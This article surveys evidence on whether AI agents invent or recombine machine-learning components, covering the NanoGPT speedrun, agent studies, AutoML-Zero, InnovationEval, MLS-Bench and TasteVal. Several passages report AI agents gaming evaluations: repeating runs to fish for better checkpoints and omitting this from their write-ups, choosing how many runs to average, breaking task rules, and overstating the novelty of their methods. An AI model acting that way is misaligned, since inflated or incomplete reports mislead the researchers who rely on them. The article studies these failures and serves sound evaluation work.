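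A third track tests only optimizers. The architecture and data are fixed, but contestants can change the optimizer, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate schedule. The track counts training steps instead of seconds, so an optimizer that takes longer per step can still win if it needs fewer steps.

Contestants publish their code, so an agent can start from the same program as a person and aim at the same target. Few other searches for components allow such a direct comparison.

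### How people made training 31 times faster

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the main track in April 2026. By then 36 contributors had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. A METR researcher, helped by Claude Code, sorted the records by where each idea came from:

| Source of the idea | Combined speedup | Example |
|---|---|---|
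| Imported from a paper or library | 6.7 times | A faster attention library |
| Adapted, with significant changes | 3.0 times | A pattern of skip connections from another kind of network |
| Invented for the speedrun | 1.6 times | Muon |

The three speedups multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. People therefore got most of their progress from existing ideas, so an agent that does the same isn't necessarily doing worse than a person.

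METR also rated how hard each idea was to think of. Shallow and moderate ideas made training about 21 times faster, out of a total speedup of 31 times. The deep ideas and Muon, METR's example of a breakthrough, account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released library. But inventions became more common as the easy imports ran out. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, while a third of the later ones were inventions. One of these, Bigram Hash Embedding, cut the time by 5.3% by giving the model extra trainable numbers that depend on each pair of neighbouring tokens.

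The list of records leaves out failed attempts. In *modded nanoGPT WR*, djdumpling (2026) describes how three Yale students worked through a couple of dozen branches of the code, covering optimizers, attention and activation functions. Their record cut the time by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds.

### Four records shared with AI

The official history credits four of the 77 records to an AI system together with a person. Brunborg (2026), in *N-gram hinted language modeling*, lists the time before and after every record since January 2025, which shows how much each of the four gained:

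| AI system | Main change | Seconds before | Seconds after | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiverge | Communication between processors; gates on skip connections | 159.4 | 157.5 | 1.2% |
| Locus | Faster code for calculating the loss | 106.9 | 105.9 | 0.9% |
| Aster | Faster memory access | 92.1 | 91.7 | 0.5% |
| Station | Higher minimum learning rate; shorter texts early in training | 91.0 | 89.8 | 1.3% |

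*Aster* (2026) reports a larger gain for its own system, from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. By the time Aster's record entered the official list, other contestants had cut the time to 92.1 seconds.

The four AI records were ordinary. There were 46 records from Hiverge's entry to the end of METR's period, and the median one cut the time by about 1%. Two of the AI records did slightly better than that and two did worse. METR rated all four as shallow to moderate in depth, and as imported or adapted. It warns against reading much into this, because four is a very small sample and looks much like a random handful of recent human records. Nobody outside the teams knows how closely people directed the agents, how many attempts failed or how much computing power they used.

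The four records also provide little evidence about machine-designed components, because Locus and Aster made existing calculations run faster and Station mostly changed training settings. Station did find a bug that people had missed for months, in which the compiled code silently ignored one of the program's settings.

### Agents against the clock

Agents working by themselves did poorly at first. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao, Magka and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 19 known improvements, each time giving them the program behind one record and asking them to reproduce the next. The agents struggled even with detailed hints about what to change.

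By early 2026 agents were running long series of experiments without such hints. In Karpathy's autoresearch, the loop behind the 700 experiments in two days, an agent edits the code that trains a small GPT, trains it for five minutes on one H100 and checks the validation loss. The goal is the lowest loss in a fixed time, rather than the shortest time to a fixed loss as in the speedrun. *AutoScientists* ran the same task with three teams of agents, one each for the architecture, the optimizer and the training schedule. It reports seven improvements, including a different order of normalization in attention and a different final learning rate, though one of the seven was only a recalibration of the starting design's score. The study compared its teams with Karpathy's single agent, so it can't show how either would do against people.

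Intology, the company behind Locus, made that comparison in May 2026. Its benchmark, NanoGPT-Bench, starts agents from an old speedrun record and measures how much of the next five months of human progress they recover with a fixed amount of H100 time. The best score was 9.3%, which Doroshenko (2026) attributes to Claude Opus 4.6 in *AI Benchmark Digest*. According to an online summary of *NanoGPT-Bench*, coding agents used most of their compute to tune settings and rarely tried new algorithms. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but still tended to avoid implementing them.

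The human progress took five months and came from many contestants, who could each build on the others' latest records, while the agents had a few days. A low score here therefore doesn't mean that agents are a tenth as good as people. But tuning settings was a poor use of the agents' time, because deeper ideas were producing some of the larger human gains by then.

### Two weeks with people's ideas

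Agents did much better on the optimizer track, where tuning counts for more. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company let two agents, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, use its idle processors for two weeks. Together they did about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 H200 hours.

The contest's reference version of Muon needs 3,500 steps. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous Speedrunning Experiment* gives the best public record at the start as 3,225. The agents then went through three main rounds:

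| Round | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First, before exchanging notes | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

People were improving their record at the same time. Before the third round, they had reached 2,990 steps and overtaken both agents. The agents retook the lead in that round, and Claude's 2,930 was 60 steps, or 2%, below the human record.

The agents relied heavily on the contest's public submissions, which they could read. Their recipes included NorMuon and MuonEq, two human-designed variants of Muon that rescale its table of updates after and before making it orthogonal, respectively. They also used Contra-Muon, a variant by a human contestant. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions after starting work, so Claude found Contra-Muon only after the agent had stopped working and Prime Intellect had restarted it. The agents did a great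 deal of testing and combining. In the last round, Claude removed parts one at a time and retuned some of the rest, which saved about 20 steps because some parts had been doing harm.

Between the first and second rounds, Prime Intellect also ran a version in which every idea had to pass a novelty check, so the agents could not simply recombine public submissions, papers and their own earlier work. The agents wrote up many ideas, but none improved on the baseline.

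This is the most direct test so far of whether agents can invent a better optimizer, and they failed it. Some good ideas may have failed because the agents tested them badly. The agents did not always retune the learning rate before testing a new optimizer, and Prime Intellect suspects that they dropped some promising directions too early. For example, they gave up on SOAP, a human-designed optimizer related to Shampoo, in the first round, but both of their final recipes use it for part of the network. The test also had no human control group. People do sometimes invent new methods on the main track, where about a third of the later records were inventions by METR's definition. However, that definition may be looser than the novelty check, and the main track allows many more kinds of change.

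People intervened in the agents' work about 100 times over the two weeks, mostly to check progress but sometimes to stop an agent from breaking the rules or spending too long on one method. The agents had first taken the goal to be beating 3,500, and an early intervention told them to keep improving on each new record. In the first round, Claude stopped for about 22 hours in total to wait for instructions. At one point it declared that it had exhausted its options, but its best result later fell by another 170 steps.

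### Eight days without the internet

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, is a larger and cleaner study. It covers 153 runs with 18 models on the same track, and each run had eight H200 processors to itself. The company suspected that reading other people's submissions had discouraged new ideas in May, so it cut off the agents' internet access. The agents received a training program with the baseline settings and knew only that a better method existed.

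To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times, with random starts that it could not change. The average loss had to be below 3.27859 rather than just below the target of 3.28. Prime Intellect chose this margin of 0.00141 so that a recipe that only just reaches the target would pass by luck about once in a thousand attempts. That corresponds to about 3.1 standard errors, which implies that single runs of the same recipe differ with a standard deviation of

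0.00141 / 3.1 × √8 ≈ 0.0013.

With one run instead of eight, the same protection would require a margin of about 0.004. Fixing the number of runs also matters, because some models in earlier experiments exploited being able to choose it, for instance by adding runs until the average happened to pass.

The stricter rule moved the baseline itself from 3,250 steps, where the contest had accepted it, to 3,290. The latest human claim stood at 2,600, and the best agent, Anthropic's Fable 5, reached 2,726. Fable 5 therefore closed this much of the gap:

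(3,290 − 2,726) / (3,290 − 2,600) = 564 / 690 = 81.7%.

The figure depends on a human result that the contest had not yet accepted and that had not passed Prime Intellect's stricter rule. If that rule also added 40 steps to the human result, the result would become 2,640 and Fable 5's share would become 86.8%, with people still ahead.

Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* gives the best run of each model. These are some of them:

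| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Gap closed | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 | Not given |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 963 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 185 |
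| Kimi K2.7 | 3,240 | 3,240 | 7.2% | 1.6 | 187 |

The final column of steps favors the models that ran longest. Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model, compared them after about a day and continued only the most promising. The 24-hour figures are also noisy, since two runs of the same model typically differed by about 54 steps. The order of Fable 5 and Opus 5 after one day is therefore uncertain, but Fable 5's lead of 170 steps over Opus 4.8 is too large to attribute to this noise. Fable 5 also slowed down, removing 280 steps on the first day and 284 over roughly the next seven and a half days.

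GPT-5.5 took part in both of Prime Intellect's studies. In May it reached 2,950 steps with access to people's submissions, and in August it stopped at 3,234 without them. In May it also had thousands of runs, help from people and Claude's notes, so internet access doesn't explain the whole gap. But Fable 5, a newer model, needed fewer steps than the best result from May without any of these three advantages. It may still have benefited indirectly from people's ideas. Many variants of Muon were public before the newest models finished training, and METR points out that such ideas can reach a model through its training data.

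### What separated strong models from weak ones

The models mostly tried the same ideas. They adjusted how the optimizer scales its updates, limited the size of weights and updates, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights near the end of training. The stronger models were better at finding out which of these worked.

Weak models often rejected a whole family of ideas after one run. Some treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea they were testing, and Grok 4.5 twice missed out on a useful normalization step because of its own scaling bugs. Strong models repeated borderline results with three random starts and used eight only when success looked likely. They also retested old conclusions. Opus 5 retuned a setting, found that a different value worked better in the new recipe, and set a new record with it. Kimi K3 deleted two parts of its previous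 record after a new normalization step made them useless. Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that each worsened results alone but helped together.

The models also differed in how they dealt with noise. Prime Intellect's instructions gave a slightly high estimate of the noise. In 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise for itself, and these runs are concentrated near the top of the table. In 42 runs the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same random start changes the loss, but by much less than a new random start does. An agent that knows this can detect smaller differences between two recipes, without extra compute, by giving both the same random start.

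Some agents tested ideas in small simulations before training a network. Kimi K3, for example, searched for better coefficients for Muon's Newton–Schulz iteration, which normally leaves numbers between about 0.68 and 1.13. It found some that brought every number to within 0.001 of 1 in an exact calculation. The network trained with them ended at a loss of 3.289, compared with 3.287 before. The difference is small enough to be noise, but there was no sign that bringing the numbers closer to 1 helped, and Kimi K3 revised its hypothesis.

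Prime Intellect's own agent software, Prime Agent, seemed to encourage this sort of side experiment. But *Prime Agent* (2026) compares the software with alternatives for three models and reports that its effect on final records was small relative to the noise.

None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect says that the winning ingredients all resembled ones already in the literature, and that it can't tell whether this reflects a limit of the models or of the contest. The optimizer track mostly rewards small improvements on the previous recipe, which gives both agents and people good reason to work on combinations and settings.

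### From 39.9 seconds to 6.7

The largest recent gain on the main track came from outside the usual list of changes. On 28 October 2026, Brunborg announced a record of 6.7 seconds, down from 39.9, a cut of 83.2%. All the earlier records since January 2025 had together cut the time by slightly less, 81.4%.

Brunborg noticed that the computers' ordinary processors were mostly idle while the H100s trained the model, and used them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table records which tokens came after a given sequence and how often. After "happy birthday to", for instance, the most common next token would probably be "you". The model receives the most common continuations as hints and learns how much weight to give them.

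Hints help most with passages that a small model sees too rarely to memorise. The validation text includes lines from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* that occur only one to five times in the table's text. Without hints, a model's loss on such passages is 3.4 to 4.6, meaning it gives the correct next token a probability of about 1% to 3%. With hints, the loss falls to 0.03 to 0.19, a probability of about 83% to 97%. But most of the overall gain comes from more ordinary repeated text, such as advertisements.

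Brunborg presents the record as personal work, so it counts as a human record. AI may still have helped, because contestants can use it to write code without listing it as a contributor. The same is true of every record counted as human, including the 2,600-step record on the optimizer track. The comparison is therefore between agents working mostly alone and people who may have had AI tools.

Versions of this idea had already appeared in the contest. Bigram Hash Embedding stored information about pairs of tokens, and the 39.9-second record included an 84.6-million-row table of longer sequences. Brunborg took the approach much further by looking up the text itself.

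No agent on the optimizer track could have made this change, because the rules fix the architecture and data. The change also shows how quickly a percentage of human progress can go out of date. If each halving of the time counts equally, an agent that matched the 39.9-second record would have equalled all human progress on the main track before Brunborg's announcement, but only about 70% of it afterwards.

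### What a contest at this size can show

Muon is the best evidence that the speedrun can produce components that are useful elsewhere, since developers later used it for large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But it is one record among nearly a hundred, and it is still unclear how much it helps large models.

Many other records depend on the contest's conditions. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a small gate that controls how much each part of attention contributes. Researchers had proposed other solutions to the same problem, but these were often incompatible with the speedrun's attention library or too slow. A developer with different software or a larger model could well choose one of them instead. Brunborg's hints may also help larger models less, because large models memorise more of their training text anyway.

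Results on the optimizer track don't depend on particular hardware, but the track ignores how long each step takes. A recipe that saves 17% of the steps, as Fable 5's did, would train more slowly overall if each step took 25% longer. Prime Intellect isn't strongly convinced that methods from the speedrun scale up or that developers would use them, and it names larger speedruns as a next step. Testing Fable 5's recipe and the 2,600-step human one on the same billion-parameter model would be more informative than another record at 124 million parameters.

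The contest also suits agents better than much other research does, because an agent gets a clear result within minutes and can try again hundreds of times. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) groups the speedrun and autoresearch with tasks that a program can score automatically, and treats research that needs human reviewers separately. A researcher working on a component for large models gets far fewer clear results and has to decide which small experiments to trust. The August study suggests that the best models are becoming good at judging noisy results, which would help with that work too, but each of their mistakes wasted only a short training run.

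## Do machines invent new methods or recombine known ones?

So far, machines have mostly recombined known methods. Swish, Lion and the agents' speedrun recipes consist largely of parts that people had already used, and AI agents have rarely produced a new method that worked when tested for this ability. People mostly recombine known methods too, and in the one test that classified both the agents' and the human experts' work, the experts didn't invent any new methods either.

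### What people contribute to a search

Sceptics argue that people deserve much of the credit for machine-designed components, because people choose the search space, the starting design and the score. The search space for Swish already contained most of its formula, and Lion's search started from AdamW. Language models also draw on human work, because they were trained on papers that describe earlier components, so an agent that proposes a variant of Muon may be reproducing one from its training data.

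Recombining known methods is a weak reason to deny machines credit, because human inventors also inherit most of what they use. Muon's inventors get credit for it even though other people invented momentum. The more serious concern is that if programs can only rearrange what people give them, their progress will depend on people continuing to supply new parts.

One way to test whether machines can invent new methods is to remove as much of the human contribution as possible. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) argued in *AutoML-Zero* that human-designed building blocks bias a search towards human-designed algorithms, and built a search with almost no such blocks.

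### Starting from arithmetic

Each candidate in Real and colleagues' search was a whole learning algorithm, written as a program with three functions. Setup sets the starting values, Predict turns an example into a prediction, and Learn receives the right answer and changes the values in memory. The instructions came from a list of 65 operations, such as adding two vectors or taking a sine. The researchers kept to mathematics that people typically learn by high school and left out derivatives and all machine learning concepts. The population started as empty programs, and evolution inserted, removed and altered instructions at random.

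Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even for fitting a simple linear relationship, only about one random program in ten million beat a standard hand-written method. On the hardest of four such tasks, only one in a trillion did, and evolutionary search succeeded about 23,000 times as often as random search. These figures come from an easier version of the space, which contained only the operations that a known solution needs. Random choice nearly matched the search method in Li and Talwalkar's architecture tests, but the search method mattered much more here.

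The main experiment ran 10,000 processes for five days on problems such as telling two kinds of small photograph apart. In the run the paper describes, the early programs were linear models that didn't learn. A flawed form of gradient descent appeared next, then a correct one. ReLU, random starting weights and gradient normalization, which rescales every gradient to the same length, came later. The last major discovery was multiplying inputs together. Given inputs of 2 and 3, the final program applies its weights to the products 4, 6 and 9 instead of the inputs, so it can respond to two pixels being bright at once. Multiplying inputs makes the program nonlinear without ReLU, which it no longer contains.

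The final program also adds random noise to its inputs. It predicts with the sum of all the weights it had during training, which classifies examples exactly as their average would. People had already published versions of all these techniques.

Real and colleagues compared it with two hand-designed methods, and spent as much computing on tuning each of those as they had spent on discovering and tuning the evolved program. These are accuracies on two-class problems:

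| Images | Linear model | Two-layer network | Evolved program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 84.1 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 59.6 | 85.1 | 88.1 |
| ImageNet, reduced in size | 76.4 | 78.4 | 80.8 |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 97.9 | 98.2 | 98.6 |

The evolved program beats a tuned baseline and keeps its lead on other datasets, but the baseline is a very simple network. The search space couldn't express convolution, which had dominated image recognition since 2012. It also couldn't express batch normalization, because its programs handle one example at a time.

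Further runs started from a working two-layer network and used modified tasks. With only 80 training examples, 8 of 30 runs evolved a noisy version of ReLU that resembles dropout, while none of 30 did with 800 examples. When training had to be short, all 30 runs evolved a learning rate that shrinks over time, a standard human technique.

When the task had ten classes instead of two, the program calculated its learning rate from the average weight in 24 of 30 runs. One program, for example, used the sine of the average's absolute value. Real and colleagues don't know why this pattern appeared. The method is the closest the study came to an idea that people had missed, but the study doesn't show that it would help a larger network.

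*AutoML-Zero* tested roughly a trillion candidates and mostly arrived at techniques already in the literature. This is good evidence that a program can find real techniques without being given them, but weak evidence that it will find better ones than people have. People also shaped the outcome, for example by supplying vectors and matrices and by separating learning from prediction. An evolved program might use an expression such as v · v as its learning rate because its value happened to work well on the search tasks. A person then had to spot this and replace the expression with a constant that could be tuned for new tasks.

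### Matching a method the agents had not seen

Language models, by contrast, start with most of the literature already in their training data. To test whether a model can go beyond that literature, researchers need a method that people have invented but that the model's training data doesn't describe.

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, built such a test, called InnovationEval. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes its first round, which used Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed method published in January 2026. SDPO is used in post-training, the stage that improves a language model after it has learned to predict text.

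In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model often receives only a signal of whether its answer was right. SDPO also uses feedback that explains the mistake. Suppose the model writes a program that crashes when a list is empty. When given the error message along with the original problem, the model assigns a higher probability to a line that checks for an empty list. SDPO trains the model to make its own better-informed predictions without the message.

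Epoch AI asked two agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing baseline, and gave each agent 3,000 GPU-hours. The agents had no internet access and had to think of the ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide when to stop.

Neither Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to SDPO's gain. Fable 5's gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, and without the parts that broke the task's rules, it achieved 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

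Both agents overstated their results. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a high score by chance more likely. Both recognized in their logs that this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the older work behind them. Prime Intellect's August speedrun fixed the number of runs, which left much less room to inflate scores by repeating them.

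Newer models had probably been trained on the SDPO paper, so the task was closer to reproducing a known method than inventing a new one. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, though its output didn't disclose this. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still fell short of the published gain.

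These extra runs make the main result harder to interpret. An agent that can't match SDPO even when given the paper would probably have failed if it had thought of the idea itself. The 15% therefore reflects difficulty in carrying out research as well as in inventing methods. SDPO is also a single target, and Epoch AI could choose it only because it had worked. Most human attempts at a new training method presumably fail too, so a typical research team with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might also have gained very little.

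### New components for 140 tasks

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is much broader, with 140 tasks. In each, an agent tries to improve one component of a machine learning system, such as an optimizer, a loss function or a normalization layer. The agent receives the code of at least three human methods for the same job. It can edit only that component, and model components have a parameter limit, so it can't succeed by making the model bigger.

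The scoring rewards methods that work in more than one setting. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The final score is the geometric mean over at least three settings, such as different datasets or model sizes. With two settings, a method that scored 80 on one and 20 on the other would get √(80 × 20) = 40, less than a method that scored 50 on both. The best human method for a task can average below 50, because different methods may be best in different settings.

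The table gives the results for the two strongest agents overall. Each could test its code three times.

| Area | Best human methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| Optimization and theory | 41.3 | **50.1** | 42.9 |
| Deep learning (architectures, losses, normalization) | 41.3 | 38.5 | **44.8** |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | **43.8** |
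| Robotics | 41.7 | **45.6** | 31.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | **35.2** | 28.2 | 26.9 |

People are ahead overall, but at least one agent beat the human methods in the two areas closest to the components discussed here, optimization and deep learning. Three of the five agents in the full comparison beat them in optimization and theory. Some of these wins could be luck, since the agents won only six of the 60 comparisons (five agents in 12 areas).

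A machine-designed component can score higher without containing a new idea. Experts who read the submissions found that the agents mostly combined parts of the human methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Genuinely new components were rare, and the agents usually didn't explain why these components should help. GPT-5.4 proposed the most unusual structures but tended to exaggerate their novelty, while Opus 4.6 tended toward careful tuning.

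More computation didn't solve this. Lyu and colleagues let Gemini 3.1 Pro make many more attempts on some of the tasks, but its gains soon levelled off. They also ran an evolutionary search that had access to only two of three settings. Its scores held steady or improved on those two but fell on the third.

MLS-Bench also restricts the search space. Lyu and colleagues let agents edit just enough code to express every established strong method for the task, but a really new method might need changes outside that region. When agents could edit more of the code, they often made irrelevant changes and did worse. The models in the main comparison date from early 2026, so newer ones may well score higher.

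### Two unpublished papers

Deciding what counts as a good answer is a large part of research, and neither benchmark lets an agent do it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (July 2026) let agents decide this in the shadow evaluations reported in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers written by people, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing to answer them. The papers' human authors then reviewed the results.

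The reviewers clearly rejected both of the agents' papers. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, the agents did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions. A second model with different agent software failed in the same ways.

The agents proposed some directions that the human reviewers found impressive, but dropped them quickly after testing them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course afterward. Automated reviews had identified many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats. Both runs ended with more than half of the budget for model use unspent.

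Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew they were reading an AI's work, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues also say that some of them are known for a particular position in the debate about self-improving AI, and that they therefore recruited collaborators with other views. The collaborators disagree about what went wrong. Some think the agents lacked creativity, and others think the agents got stuck on an early choice and couldn't use criticism.

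### Choosing experiments

The best evidence on the other side comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results. This is a different skill from inventing methods. A researcher who knows ten techniques but can test only four needs it to pick the right four, while inventing a method would mean coming up with a new technique.

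TasteVal has eight tasks, including choosing training data and training small language models. The model under test describes an experiment in words, and the same separate agent always writes the code and reports the results, which separates judgment from programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind to do the same tasks in the same way. Every participant had 40 hours on one H100 processor.

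They compared the computing that the model and the expert needed to reach the same score:

compute multiplier = expert's GPU-hours / model's GPU-hours.

Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would reach in about 17 hours what took an expert 40. The comparison favors the expert, because it uses the best of at least two experts for each task but the model's average over six runs. An Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, and an expert run cost $9,123.

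The 95% interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the true advantage could be anything from slight to very large. The interval is wide mainly because there were only eight tasks and the results differed greatly between them. Opus 5.5 refused to do one task, but excluding it from the whole comparison hardly changed the model's multiplier.

The tasks suited the models in some ways. Each submission received a clear score, usually in under ten minutes, which much real research doesn't offer. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from an older model, Opus 5.0, on four of the tasks, its multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This estimate is rough, and the experts used for comparison could see their scores. Models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts measured the noise in their first experiment, whereas Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run.

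But this skill is improving quickly. Since December 2025 the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results, regardless of how much computing they used, has grown much more steadily, doubling about every 15 months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that such abilities are getting harder to measure. Results for models from early 2026, such as those in MLS-Bench, are therefore a poor guide to what current models can do.

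TasteVal also looked for inventions. Jaffe and Sherburn had a language model with web access compare 540 of the models' final submissions with the literature and sort them into four classes. It sorted the human submissions too:

| Class | Meaning | Share of human submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe with adjusted settings | 20% |
| Composed | A new combination of published parts | 72% |
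| Modified | At least one part has a changed structure | 8% |
| Invented | At least one part is new to the literature | 0% |

None of the 540 model submissions counted as invented, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs. So Opus 5.5 outperformed the experts without inventing anything, and the experts had not needed to invent anything either. The more efficient runs relied more on new combinations and less on tuning. This shows that inventing is seldom the best use of the time on short, well-defined problems. It doesn't show that people rarely invent, because there were only a couple of dozen experts, with 40 hours of computing each.

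### Is recombination a lesser achievement?

Many celebrated human advances are recombinations, and if recombinations don't count as inventions, hardly anything in the field does. The transformer combined attention, skip connections and layer normalization, all already published, and its boldest step was to leave out the recurrent part of earlier language networks. Muon combines momentum with a much older method from numerical mathematics. SDPO, which the agents failed to match, combines reinforcement learning with distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions.

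Combining known techniques is also hard because there are so many combinations. Fifty techniques can form 2,118,760 different sets of five, not counting different settings. People will never try most of them, but programs can try many more than people can. This version of the optimists' argument doesn't require machines to invent new methods.

How much machines achieve seems to depend on how thoroughly people have already searched. *AutoRAGBench* (2026) asked agents to build systems that look up documents before answering questions. Starting with no code, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 56.1 over nine tasks, compared with 44.4 for the best human systems. When it started from a human system on seven of the tasks, it improved the score by an average of 16.6 points.

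*AUTOEMBED* (El Assadi, Chung and Shah, 2026) reported quite different results when agents trained models that turn texts into lists of numbers so that a computer can compare their meanings. All four agents raised the score of an untrained starting point from 38.0 to around 60, and the best came within 1.5 points of a published model of the same size. But none meaningfully improved a model that was already strong. A document search system has many parts that people must fit to each new task, which may leave more combinations untried.

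Unlike invention, recombination can run out of good parts. On the speedrun's main track, inventions became more common as the methods that were easy to import ran out. Agents that could only recombine would fall behind at that stage unless someone kept supplying new parts. When Prime Intellect required its speedrun agents to propose only new ideas, none of the ideas beat the baseline.

Yet language models have produced mathematical constructions that experts found completely unfamiliar, so they can probably have new ideas. Developing those ideas may be harder for them. A checker can accept an unfamiliar proof as soon as it is correct, but an unfamiliar optimizer usually starts out worse than one that people have refined for years, and it needs several rounds of adjustment before anyone can tell whether it is good. Agents in both the speedrun and the shadow evaluations tended to drop unusual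 ideas after one or two poor results. If that is the main obstacle, better judgment about experiments, which is improving quickly on TasteVal, could also lead to more inventions.

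## How much does the limited track record show?

People designed almost every component of DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3, two leading models of 2026 whose parameters anyone can download. The clearest exception is Swish, which DeepSeek-V4 uses inside a layer that a person devised. The known improvements that programs have made to the training of large models are mostly faster code for existing components. This record is fairly good evidence that the searches Google ran from 2016 to 2023 produced little that was useful in large language models, but weak evidence about today's AI agents, whose designs have hardly had time to reach a large model.

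### What two leading models are made of

The Chinese company DeepSeek describes its model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger of its two versions has 1.6 trillion parameters. Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion, and Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) lists its main parts. Both models contain a mixture of experts, a layer of several hundred small networks called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, 6 of 384 in the larger DeepSeek-V4 and 16 of 896 in K3.

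The names in this table are those of the inventors:

| Part | DeepSeek-V4 | Kimi K3 | Found by search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Two kinds of compressed attention (DeepSeek, 2026) | Kimi Delta Attention (Moonshot, 2025); latent attention (DeepSeek, 2024) with a gate | No for DeepSeek-V4; K3 has a convolution like Primer's |
| Position encoding (marks word order) | RoPE (Su and colleagues, 2021) | None | No |
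| Normalization | RMSNorm (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) | RMSNorm | No |
| Activation | SwiGLU (Shazeer, 2020), with limits | SiTU-GLU (Moonshot, 2026) | Partly, through Swish |
| Expert routing | DeepSeekMoE (Dai and colleagues, 2024) | LatentMoE (NVIDIA, 2025) | No |
| Skip connections | Constrained hyper-connections (Xie and colleagues, 2026) | Attention residuals (Moonshot, 2026) | No |
| Optimizer | Muon (Jordan and colleagues, 2024), with AdamW for some parts | Muon, applied to each attention head separately | No |
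| Reinforcement learning objective | GRPO (DeepSeek, 2024), then distillation | Reinforcement learning, then distillation | No |

"No" means that people published the component without reporting an automated search. They may still have had help from language models, which technical reports seldom mention.

Moonshot's diagram of Kimi Delta Attention, a linear attention layer, shows a small convolution after each of the query, key and value projections. The Primer search made the same change to the transformer in 2021. But SemiAnalysis traces Kimi Delta Attention to earlier linear attention layers designed by humans, including DeltaNet, and people working on those layers could have added the convolution without knowing about Primer. It is therefore unclear how much the search influenced the layer.

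### Who gets the credit for SwiGLU?

SwiGLU computes

Swish(ux) · vx,

where u and v are trainable weights. If ux is 2 and vx is 3, the result is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. People invented this kind of gate, in which one signal multiplies another, and Noam Shazeer put Swish into it in 2020, along with alternatives such as ReLU and GELU. The gate matters more than the function inside it, since a gate with no activation function keeps most of the benefit.

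The formula already existed under the name SiLU, so Shazeer could have used it without Google's 2017 search. The search probably helped mainly by making the function well known.

SwiGLU may also be falling out of use. Its output has no upper limit, and very large values can make training unstable. DeepSeek therefore caps ux at 10 and keeps vx between −10 and 10, so the output can't exceed about 100. Moonshot still used SwiGLU in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026), but K3 replaces it with SiTU-GLU, which levels off smoothly. In *Kimi K3*, a summary of the technical report, arxiviq gives the new function's two caps as 4 and 25, which again limits the output to 100. In both cases people found the problem during large training runs and fixed it by hand.

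DeepSeek wants to drop SwiGLU too, because calculating its exponentials and divisions delays the matrix multiplications around it. It suggests a function that needs neither and takes little compute, but doesn't name one. Squared ReLU fits that description and scored about as well as SwiGLU in Zhao and colleagues' tests. So a function found by search could still replace one that people assembled, for a reason unrelated to the original search.

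### Machine-made gains that reached production

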